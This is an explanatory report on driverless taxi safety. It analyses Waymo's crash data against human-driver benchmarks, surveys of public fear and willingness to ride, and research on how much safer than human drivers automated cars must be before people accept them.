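The figures for human drivers are estimates, and the size of Waymo's advantage depends on them. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers divide the police figure by 0.68. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

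The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest step to challenge, because it applies a national estimate to particular cities. Removing it entirely lowers the human injury rate to

3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 crashes per million miles

and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. Los Angeles is the least favourable of the five areas for Waymo, with a reduction of 65%. Without the correction, the reduction there is about 49%. The choice of method therefore affects the size of the advantage, but this step could not have created it. The figures for serious injuries and airbags include no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

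The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It also covers all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. That is the right comparison for judging how the taxis affect road safety in a city, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and Uber would want a comparison with professional drivers. Waymo says no public data source reports both crashes and miles driven for taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

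Waymo also benefits from a favorable result, but outside checks limit how far this could distort it. Companies must report these crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate inconsistencies. Waymo publishes the report numbers so that outsiders can repeat the analysis, and peer-reviewed journals have published the main methods.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check on safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars generated 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against only the newest human-driven cars, which have modern safety features, so the advantage doesn't come merely from comparing new cars with old ones.

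*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. It compares their mix of crash types with that of human drivers, which requires no mileage figures. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's for intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes. Because the comparison doesn't measure how often crashes happen, it supports the pattern in Waymo's results but can't confirm the overall crash rate.

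The figures apply only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) notes that they travel only on city roads the company has already mapped, and the cities in the comparison have little snow. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) mentions driverless taxis that passed stopped school buses and drove through active police scenes.

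### What the miles can show about deaths

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), American roads have had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, the number of deaths to expect over Waymo's distance is

2.713 × 1.1 ≈ 3.0 to 2.713 × 1.4 ≈ 3.8

This is rough, since the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's published comparisons combine deaths and serious injuries into one category. Only about three of its crashes fall into that category, so at most about three were fatal, excluding any for which Waymo could not obtain a police report.

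Three fatal crashes would be an ordinary result for cars exactly as deadly as human drivers. Even a record with no deaths would be only moderately strong evidence that the cars were safer, because cars with the human death rate would still have between an *e*^(−3.8) ≈ 2% and an *e*^(−3.0) ≈ 5% chance of causing none. Waymo would need to drive several times as many miles to measure a reduction in deaths with any precision.

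The result for serious injuries and deaths combined is much more certain. Three crashes were observed, and although the long-run average for the same distance could plausibly be as high as nine, that would still be about 85% below the 58 expected of human drivers. Cars with so few serious crashes can reasonably be expected to kill fewer people too, but this is an inference from the injuries. A rare software fault could cause deaths without having shown up in the crashes so far.

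### Missed forecasts

People have had good reason to doubt the industry's predictions, though not its crash data. In 2016, Ford announced that it would have driverless cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that there would be more than a million driverless Tesla taxis the following year. Neither prediction came true, and driverless taxis spread to a significant number of American cities only in the mid-2020s.

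The public was optimistic too. In AAA's 2019 poll, 55% of Americans expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029. When YouGov asked in 2026 when driverless cars would become widespread on American roads, 5% said they already were and 25% expected it by 2049. The questions and samples differ, but people probably now expect driverless cars to arrive many years later than they did in 2019.

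A history of missed deadlines is a stronger reason to distrust the next deadline than to distrust a count of crashes that have already happened. But people who don't follow the subject may think a company that was wrong about the date is likely to be wrong about safety too.

### Fear of riding since 2017

AAA has the longest survey series on fear of self-driving cars. The table shows the share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in one.

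| AAA survey | Afraid to ride (%) |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78 |
| December 2017 | 63 |
| April 2018 | 73 |
| 2019 | 71 |
| 2022 | 55 |
| 2023 | 68 |
| 2024 | 66 |
| 2025 | 61 |

Each survey has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a change between two of them has to exceed roughly 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall during 2017, the rise in early 2018 and the jump in 2023 were all larger than that, but the fall from 2024 to 2025 was not.

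A fatal crash may explain the rise in fear in 2018. That March, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, and AAA ran its survey a few weeks later. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that fear rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%. AAA concluded that any incident was likely to shake trust.

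Later surveys fit that conclusion less well. In Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, AAA points to several well-publicised failures to explain its 2024 result. But fear was no higher in 2024 than in 2023, even though a driverless taxi run by Cruise had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street between the two surveys, in October 2023. Perhaps most people who could be frightened by such news were already afraid.

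The series seems to show a decline in fear from 78% to 61% over eight years, but the rise in unsure answers that affects AAA's figures on trust could account for all of it. In early 2017, 19% would trust the car and hardly anyone was unsure. In 2025, AAA found that 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car. Leaving out the unsure answers, the share who were afraid was

78 / (78 + 19) ≈ 80% in early 2017
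61 / (61 + 13) ≈ 82% in 2025

By this measure, fear was about the same when almost nobody could take a driverless taxi as when Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of rides a week. The share was even higher in 2024, at 88%. People who now say they are unsure may be less hostile than those who say they are afraid, but the series is still poor evidence that Americans have become more willing to ride.

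Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable* reports similar results from Pew's probability panel in February 2026. In that survey, 71% of adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable.

### More trust in partial automation, less in driverless taxis

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that AAA set up, surveys about 2,000 drivers from a probability panel each summer. Its survey is somewhat less vague than the main AAA series. Drivers first watch a video that explains the levels of automation, and the foundation excludes those who say they understand little or nothing about the subject. To measure preference, it asks which level they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier.

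Between 2019 and 2025, drivers increasingly chose partial automation (Level 2), whose share ranged from 20% to 26%. Trust in Level 2 rose and every concern about it declined, while trust in Levels 4 and 5, where the car needs no supervision, fell. In 2025, 81% of drivers were extremely or very concerned that a Level 5 car would malfunction, compared with 47% for Level 2.

The foundation also has answers from 316 drivers who took part both in 2019 or 2020 and in 2024 or 2025. Among those who had first preferred Level 4 or Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level. This alone proves little. Anyone who starts at the top of a scale and changes their answer can only move down, and many people at the bottom moved up. But the movements did not cancel out. Combining the foundation's figures for each starting level gives these totals:

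| Preferred level | 2019 or 2020 (%) | 2024 or 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 or 1 | 20 | 22 |
| Level 2 | 24 | 32 |
| Level 3 | 22 | 21 |
| Level 4 or 5 | 34 | 25 |

About 54 people stopped preferring a car that needs no supervision, and about 27 began to prefer one. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. The foundation notes that the 316 people may not represent all American drivers, but their answers at least show that the national trend reflects real changes of mind.

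Familiarity could partly explain why attitudes to Level 2 features and driverless taxis differ. Most newer cars have Level 2 features, so drivers can try them and switch them off, while most Americans know driverless taxis only from the news. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that reports of crashes and risky manoeuvres have raised doubts. Level 2 also leaves the driver in charge, and experiments could test how much that matters.

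Comfort with full automation also depends on the vehicle. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of drivers who would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in a fully automated vehicle fell for taxis, buses and private cars, but rose for subways and trains, where it was already highest. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* likewise found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Underground services, especially with a member of staff on board. Trains run on their own tracks and can't swerve into pedestrians, and cities have run driverless ones for decades. So people who refuse a driverless taxi often don't object to automation in general.

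### What a human driver is worth to passengers

In a November 2026 poll of 1,000 Toronto residents, 64% supported Waymo tests with a human driver behind the wheel, but only 36% supported paid rides without one, and 51% opposed them (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). Waymo had begun testing in the city in October and planned to carry passengers from 2028. Liaison Strategies conducted the poll through automated calls to random phone numbers.

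The poll then offered two rides that would arrive at the same time. The table shows what people chose.

| Fares | Car with a driver (%) | Waymo (%) | Neither or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $20 | 71 | 15 | 14 |
| Driver $20, Waymo $15 | nearly 60 | 27 | about 13 |

Torontonians' answers fall roughly into three groups. Almost 60% would take the car with a driver even if a Waymo cost $5 less, so having a driver is worth more than $5 to them, or a quarter of the fare. About 11% would choose the driver at equal fares but wouldn't pay that much extra for one. Another 15% would rather have no driver even without a discount.

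Two prices aren't enough to show what discount would divide passengers equally, but they allow a guess. At equal fares, the odds of choosing the driver were 71 to 15, or about 4.7. With Waymo $5 cheaper they were 60 to 27, or about 2.2. If every further $5 cut the odds by the same factor of 2.1, a $10 discount would bring them to

4.7 / 2.1² ≈ 1.1

which is nearly even. On that assumption, Waymo would have to charge about half the usual fare to attract as many Torontonians as a car with a driver. The true figure could be quite different, because some people may refuse at any price.

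Some of the premium must reflect things other than fear. Passengers may want help with luggage, someone to talk to, or a job for the driver. In YouGov's American poll, 49% called the lack of human assistance a disadvantage of driverless taxis. Others see the missing driver as a benefit. The most popular advantages were not having to tip (45%), availability at all hours (40%) and no social interaction (34%), while only 17% named fewer accidents. The 15% of Torontonians who chose Waymo at the same price may want to be left alone.

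The poll choices were also hypothetical, and nobody in Toronto had yet been able to hail a Waymo. A passenger who could actually save $5 on a cold night might decide differently, but people may also exaggerate their interest in a bargain they don't have to take.

Many Torontonians would allow driverless rides they would not take themselves. While 36% supported paid driverless rides, 15% would choose one at the same fare. When pollsters asked what should happen next, 30% wanted to try driverless rides in selected areas and 11% wanted a permanent paid service, so about 41% would accept driverless rides in some form. Another 35% wanted more testing with a driver, and 18% wanted testing to end. Asked about people walking or cycling, 45% thought driverless cars would make the streets more dangerous for them, and 19% thought the cars would make the streets safer.

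### Britain and other countries

Britons seem to prefer human drivers even more strongly. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between a taxi with a driver and a driverless one, at equal cost and convenience. 85% chose the taxi with a driver and 6% chose the driverless one. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

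Reports differ on what bothers Britons most about driverless cars. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, says job losses are the biggest fear. In a June 2026 survey for the Greater London Authority, the most common concerns were how the cars would respond to emergencies and other unexpected situations (48%), danger on the roads (41%) and technical failure (39%). That survey asked Londoners about using the cars, which may have drawn their attention away from drivers' jobs. Of the 1,053 Londoners surveyed, 29% supported driverless passenger vehicles in the city, 42% opposed them, and 29% said they were likely to use them.

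According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. Americans are less sure. In YouGov's May poll, 30% thought a driverless car would be the safer ride in 50 years, 34% thought a car with an average driver would be, and 26% did not know.

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) gives the widest comparison, using International Social Survey Programme surveys of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. People rated how comfortable they would be in a driverless car from 0 to 10, and on average 57% answered between 0 and 3. Americans were less comfortable than average, while people in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable, as they were with AI in general in Pew's surveys.

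But differences between countries explained only 5 to 7% of the variation in people's answers about driverless cars, robotic surgery and jobs. Those differences may also partly reflect when each country was surveyed, because the fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, and driverless taxis went from a curiosity to a regular service in some American cities during that time.

### Who actually rides

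Use of driverless taxis has grown quickly while national opinion of them has stayed negative. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By early 2026, its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo. In February 2026 it opened in Houston and Dallas to people who had joined an interest list, and by August it had carried more than 100,000 of them in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas. Waymo opened both services to everyone that month.

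These numbers are consistent with the polls. Even if a different person had taken each of the 250,000 weekly rides, the riders in any one week would have been about one in a thousand American adults. The 7% of adults who told Pew they would be extremely or very comfortable amount to roughly 19 million people, far more than Waymo's fleet could carry. A company can grow for years by serving a willing minority, because its growth depends on how many cars it has and where it may operate. That growth is little evidence of what the majority who would rather not ride think.

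Surveys show that few people ride in driverless taxis, even where they operate. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. In the previous year, 5% had used a driverless taxi, compared with 28% who had used a service such as Uber or Lyft (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Waymo serves only part of the county, so some residents had no chance to try it. In YouGov's national poll, 19% of Americans thought driverless taxis were available in their city or town, and 3% had ridden in one there, or about one in six of those who thought they were available.

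By comparison, 32% of Americans in the same poll said they definitely or probably would want to ride if they had the opportunity, and another 4% already had. So far, more people say they would ride than have done so, whereas we would expect the reverse if people secretly liked the taxis more than they admitted. Much of the difference may be because people have little occasion to ride, since most people in Los Angeles County don't take ride-hailing trips of any kind.

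The Los Angeles results also show that safety means more than avoiding crashes. Only 9% of residents considered driverless taxis safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. The researchers could not tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or the human drivers around it. But 23% thought driverless taxis safe or very safe from harassment and crime, compared with 17% for rides with a driver. Among women the figures were 21% and 13%, so a woman travelling alone at night might reasonably choose a driverless taxi even if she thinks it more likely to crash.

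YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while the share who would consider using it rose. The two changes may come from different people. As Waymo enters new cities, some residents gain a service they want, while others resent having its cars on their streets. That resentment can lower the average impression of the company even as it gains customers.

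### Whether riding changes people's minds

Industry representatives often expect fear to fade once people have tried a driverless car. Matthew Conde of AAA Idaho, who rode in one in Arizona, thinks the experience may quickly reduce some fears. Regional figures are consistent with this. GWI's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025) found that 30% of Californians would be very or extremely comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 17% of Americans. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 22% of people in the western states were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast, where driverless taxis were much rarer.

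Riding alone can't account for a difference that large. About a quarter of American adults live in the West, and 4% of the country has ridden in a driverless car. Even if all of those riders lived in the West, only about one westerner in six would have ridden. If all of them had been very worried beforehand and lost that worry during the ride, that still wouldn't account for the whole gap with the Northeast. Seeing the cars on the street every day could matter more than riding in them. Westerners may also have been keener on new technology to begin with.

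Comparing riders with non-riders would be more misleading still, because people choose whether to ride. Imagine a city where 30% of residents are comfortable with driverless taxis. Suppose that 15% of the comfortable residents try one, but only 1% of the others do. The share of riders who are comfortable is then

(0.30 × 15%) / (0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 1%) ≈ 87%

Riders would look almost three times as comfortable as the city as a whole, even though riding had changed no one's mind. Riders make up 5.2% of the city in this example, close to the figure for Los Angeles County.

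Questioning the same people before and after their first ride removes this error, but only for people who agree to ride. If the most frightened people decline, the result describes people who were already partly persuaded. To find out how a ride affects the others, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group that includes frightened people, then compare everyone who was offered a ride, including those who declined, with everyone who was not.

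People also can't learn much about crash risk from a good first ride. At the rates Waymo reports, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of a crash that injures someone if an average human drives, and about a 1 in 300,000 chance in a Waymo. A person who took such a trip every day for ten years would have about a 93% chance of avoiding an injury crash with human drivers and about a 99% chance with Waymo, so most passengers would have the same uneventful experience with either. If riding makes people more comfortable, this is probably because the car brakes smoothly and behaves predictably, which a car could do without being safer than a human driver.

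## How safe a driverless car must be before people accept it

Despite Waymo's crash record, most Americans think a car with an average human driver is safer than a driverless one. People may also hold machines to a stricter standard than human drivers, so they might not find a driverless car safe enough even if they knew it was somewhat safer. Researchers began studying how much risk people accept from different sources decades before anyone could ride in a driverless car.

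### Chosen and imposed risks

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electric power. If he was right, people might tolerate far less risk as passengers in a driverless car than as drivers.

Starr used accident records, not surveys. His method, known as revealed preferences, assumes that society has already settled on an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, and that this balance will last. For each activity he estimated a death rate and a benefit in dollars, then plotted one against the other. Voluntary activities seemed to lie along one curve and involuntary ones along another, with about a thousandth of the risk for the same benefit. He also concluded that the risk people accept grows roughly with the cube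 of the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own data and got different results. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's place on the chart was arbitrary. Without it, accepted risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities, but only with the power of 1.8 for voluntary ones. If *B* is the benefit, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is then proportional to

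*B*^1.8 / *B*^6 = *B*^(−4.2)

A tenfold increase in benefit would therefore divide the ratio by 10^4.2, or about 16,000. The two curves cross, so the distance between them has no single value.

The estimates of benefit were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of national income per head. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gave about $100. The curve was based on so few points that moving one of them that far would change the whole curve.

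People who cited Starr's figures often left out the caveats he attached to them. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and personal control seem to affect which risks people accept, and objected only to putting a number on the effect. The number would also be a poor guide to driverless cars, because Starr counted motor vehicles as an involuntary risk, and many people would say they choose to drive.

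### Asking people what risk they accept

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. Their 76 participants were members of the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and some members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the method in *What makes risk acceptable?* and report a repeat with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

Participants judge 30 activities and technologies. Some rate how likely each is to kill people, giving the least risky item a score of 10 and an item twice as risky a score of 20. Others rate benefits in the same way. Everyone then says whether each risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, how many times safer the item would have to be. The acceptable risk is the perceived risk divided by that number. In 2013, for example, the people who rated risks gave motor vehicles an average score of 50 and wanted them 7.9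 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 50 / 7.9 ≈ 6.3.

Participants also rate each item on nine scales, such as how new the risk is, whether people take it voluntarily, and whether skill or care can prevent harm. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding such patterns, reduces the nine scales to two main dimensions. Dread is high for risks that are frightening, often fatal and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity, which the researchers call "unknown risk", is high for risks that are new, slow to cause harm and poorly understood. In 1978, nuclear power scored especially high on both dimensions.

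Later studies treat lack of control as part of dread, but in the 1978 data it was linked mainly to unfamiliarity. A loading measures how closely a scale follows a dimension, from −1 to 1. In 1978, controllability had a loading of −0.83 on unfamiliarity and −0.24 on dread. In 2013, its loadings were −0.34 on unfamiliarity and −0.88 on dread. Both samples were too small to show whether people's thinking had changed. The two dimensions are hard to separate for driverless cars because the technology is new and takes control away from the driver.

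These ratings give little support to the idea that people accept less risk wherever they lack control. In 2013, participants thought people had much less control over the risks of commercial flights than of motor vehicles (2.7 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale). Yet they would have accepted slightly riskier flights, but wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer. Across the 30 items, unfamiliarity lowered the risk people would accept, while dread had no significant effect.

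The figure for motor vehicles also suggests that people would demand some of the same safety from any car, driverless or not. They still use cars they call too dangerous, so their stated demands don't reliably show what they would refuse to use.

### Feeling safer at the wheel

In 1993, psychologist Frank McKenna tested whether people feel safe in cars because they are optimistic about everything or because they think they are in control. He asked people to compare their own chance of an accident with the average person's, both as a driver and as a passenger. A general optimist should expect to be safer than average in either seat, but McKenna's participants thought they were safer only as drivers. In a second study, participants felt safer than others mainly from accidents that a driver could do something to avoid. McKenna concluded that they had an illusion of control, meaning they overestimated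 how far their own actions protected them.

Control also affects how much risk people choose to take. In 1999, Horswill and McKenna showed people films of traffic and asked some to imagine they were driving and others to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving accepted more risk. Both groups saw the same traffic, so the difference had to come from the role, though people might choose differently on a real journey.

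People who hand over the driving may therefore lose the feeling that they are safer than others, and want a safer car to make up for it. But they would lose that feeling just as much if a friend drove, so this reaction need not involve any dislike of machines.

### Four or five times as safe

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China how acceptable they found various levels of road risk. They randomly assigned 239 people to judge human-driven cars and 260 to judge self-driving ones. Each person saw a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and rated each as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. The researchers calculated a curve showing how the share of people accepting a risk fell as the risk rose, then used it to find the risk that a given share would accept.

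Half of the respondents would accept about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human-driven cars, but only 0.5 from self-driving cars. On this measure, self-driving cars had to be

2.1 / 0.5 ≈ 4.2

times as safe. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The table shows how many times as safe self-driving cars had to be, averaged over the risks that between 30% and 80% of people would accept.

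| Harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Damage to property only | 3.5 | 3.5 |

An advantage of this design is that participants did not have to say how many times safer a driverless car must be or compare the two kinds of car, so they could not adjust one answer to look consistent with the other. But interviewers recruited participants in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and the samples do not represent either country's population.

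The ratios are also more believable than the death rates behind them. The actual death rate on South Korean roads was about 8 times the rate that half of the respondents would accept from human-driven cars, and in China it was about 90 times. Many people struggle to tell very small numbers apart, and some may reject any number of deaths on a questionnaire.

This weakens a second, much stricter standard. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the Chinese study classed a four- to fivefold improvement, or 75% to 80% fewer deaths, as "tolerable", and a hundredfold improvement as "broadly acceptable", which would make cars about as safe as trains and airliners. The stricter standard is based on comparing people's answers with the actual death rate. By that reasoning, ordinary cars in China would have to become 90 times safer, although hundreds of millions of people there already use them.

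Liu and colleagues checked the lower figure by telling 120 young South Koreans about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. Their willingness to ride averaged 5.6 out of 10. An earlier group had given 4.6 to a self-driving taxi that was only as safe as the average driver, and another had given about 6 to a human taxi driver with average safety. The gap between 5.6 and 6 could be due to chance. These results fit a demand for cars four to five times as safe but don't establish it, because the researchers didn't test any other multiple, and a taxi twice as safe might have done as well.

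Measured by injury crashes, Waymo's cars already meet this standard, at about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers. But the standard has hardly mattered so far for most Americans, because they don't believe driverless cars are any safer.

### The better-than-average effect

American surveys have also found that people want driverless cars to be very safe, and the results suggest a cause other than fear of machines. For *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 members of YouGov's panel to imagine a ride-hailing company that either offered self-driving cars or published its human drivers' safety records. Respondents said how much safer than the average driver the car or the person would have to be before they would ride. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

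The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. This is an example of the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* explains that this affects demand because a car slightly safer than the average driver seems safer only to people who think their own driving is average or worse.

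A short calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose someone believes that they have a share *s* fewer accidents than the average driver. To match them, a driverless car has to be

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as safe as average. At the median answer of 0.66, this is 1 / 0.34 ≈ 2.9. About half of these respondents would therefore see no gain in safety from a car that was less than about three times as safe as the average driver, even if they judged the car exactly as they judge themselves. That is more than half of the four- to fivefold improvement that people in China and South Korea wanted, although those surveys asked a different question.

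Some of these confident drivers may be right. A few very dangerous drivers raise the average accident rate, so most people can be safer than average. If 10% of drivers have six times as many accidents as everyone else, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 times the ordinary driver's rate, and 90% of drivers are a third safer than average. Shariff and colleagues avoided this problem in a second survey by asking 896 Americans to rank themselves among the country's drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, whereas accurate rankings would put the median at about 50%.

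Respondents who thought they drove more safely than a given standard were less likely to accept a self-driving car that just met it. In the first survey, the odds of accepting a car 75% safer than average were about 77% lower among people who thought they were even safer than that. When the second survey used ranks, the odds at the same point on the scale were only about 46% lower. People rated their own safety and the safety they required of the car on the same 100-point scale, so a habit of choosing high numbers could explain some of this link.

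An experiment suggests that people's confidence in their own driving may not cause them to demand safer self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants about the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. Those participants ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd among the rest. They also demanded less safety of a human driver, but not significantly less of a self-driving car.

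On average, participants in this experiment wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The standard for self-driving cars was therefore 29 percentage points above the median driver, but 18 of those points also applied to human drivers. The better-than-average effect may well explain much of those 18 points. Shariff and colleagues attribute the other 11, which applied only to self-driving cars, to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person.

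These surveys asked what people would ride in themselves, but people can want something different for everyone else. Liu and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan on driverless cars in crashes where not everyone can be saved. Participants wanted others to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers no matter what. The level of safety people would require by law may therefore differ from the level they require before they will ride.

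### What a stricter standard means in deaths

The table is based on an American death rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles, which is within the recent range, and an assumed 3.3 trillion miles of driving a year.

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths a year if all driving met it |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the average driver | 1.2 | 39,600 |
| 10% safer | 1.08 | 35,600 |
| Five times as safe | 0.24 | 7,900 |

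Waiting for the strictest of these standards could cost many lives. Suppose that driverless cars are now as safe as the average driver, could take over a tenth of all miles at once, and will improve steadily until they are five times as safe in ten years. Their average death rate over the decade would be 0.72. A tenth of annual driving is 3,300 times 100 million miles, so keeping the cars off the road until they meet the standard would cost

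(1.2 − 0.72) × 3,300 × 10 ≈ 15,800 lives

Shariff and colleagues report a larger estimate from a more detailed model by Kalra and Groves at RAND, a research organisation. In that model, allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years. One reason is that cars on the road would gather data and so improve faster.

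These savings depend on people using the cars, and few say they would ride in one that was only 10% safer. Liu and colleagues also warn that people overreact to crashes involving self-driving cars, so a series of deaths soon after an early launch might put them off the technology. In the example above, once the cars were five times as safe, every further year without them would result in (1.2 − 0.24) × 3,300 ≈ 3,200 more deaths. If a backlash delayed the cars for five years beyond the ten-year wait, it would therefore lead to about as many deaths as a smooth early launch would prevent.

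### Reasons for demanding more than average

The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose, for illustration, that drunk drivers cause 30% of road deaths while driving 1% of the miles. Everyone else then causes

1.2 × 0.70 / 0.99 ≈ 0.85 deaths per 100 million miles

A driverless car that is 10% safer than average, at 1.08, would be about 27% more dangerous than the sober drivers it replaced. It would save lives only if enough of its passengers would otherwise have driven drunk. This is a good reason to ask for better than average safety, but it doesn't justify asking for a fivefold improvement. A car 1.4 times as safe as average would match the sober drivers in this example.

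A large margin also makes safety easier to prove. Over a billion miles, cars as deadly as the average driver would cause about 12 deaths, and cars five times as safe would cause 2.4. The safer cars would have a 96% chance of causing five deaths or fewer, and the average ones only a 2% chance, so the record would usually tell them apart. To distinguish a car that is 10% safer from an average one, the expected number of deaths *E* has to be large enough that a tenth of it exceeds the play of chance:

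0.1 × *E* = 1.96 × √*E*, so *E* ≈ 384

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, it would take about 32 billion miles of driving to show from deaths alone that driverless cars are 10% safer than human drivers. A regulator who approved cars for being 10% safer would therefore have to rely on data from less serious crashes, on simulations, or on the company's word.

Thousands of driverless cars running the same software could also make the same mistake on the same day, whereas one human driver falling asleep doesn't make others do the same. A fault that had a 1% chance of occurring in any year and would kill 1,000 people would add an average of 10 deaths a year, but in most decades it wouldn't appear in the crash record. A good average can therefore hide the risk of catastrophe that worries some people. However, a company can correct a fault in every car at once, while each generation of human drivers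 makes the same mistakes. Testing updates and releasing them gradually would probably deal with the danger better than requiring a lower average death rate, because cars could meet that requirement with the fault still in place.

Consent matters most for people outside the car. A passenger chooses to ride, but a pedestrian has no say in whether a company tests its cars on the street, and may get nothing in return. Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks is relevant here even if his number was wrong. But human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians without their consent. Consent therefore supports a rule that driverless cars must not make pedestrians worse off, but it is harder to see why it would require the cars to be five times as safe.

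Blame may explain more of the demand. Shariff and colleagues describe research by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) on betrayal aversion, the strong reaction people have when something meant to protect them causes harm. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of itself causing harm. If all of these failures are equally bad, participants accepted almost twice the total risk to avoid a very small chance of betrayal. Advocates of driverless cars have often promised to prevent 90% or more of road deaths, so people may see each death the cars cause as a broken promise.

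Whether betrayal deserves this much weight is a question of values. Someone can reasonably think a death caused by a company's product is worse than one caused by another driver's mistake, because the company planned the product and profits from it. But a policy based on that view leads to more deaths in total, and the people who die in ordinary crashes while the cars wait for approval have not agreed to it.

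### How much perceived control explains

Perceived control, the belief that one can influence or stop the car, could also help explain why people expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. In *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's invehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles*, a review of research on passengers, Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) suggest that passengers may see more risk than drivers do because they can't intervene. This is plausible, but the review doesn't test it.

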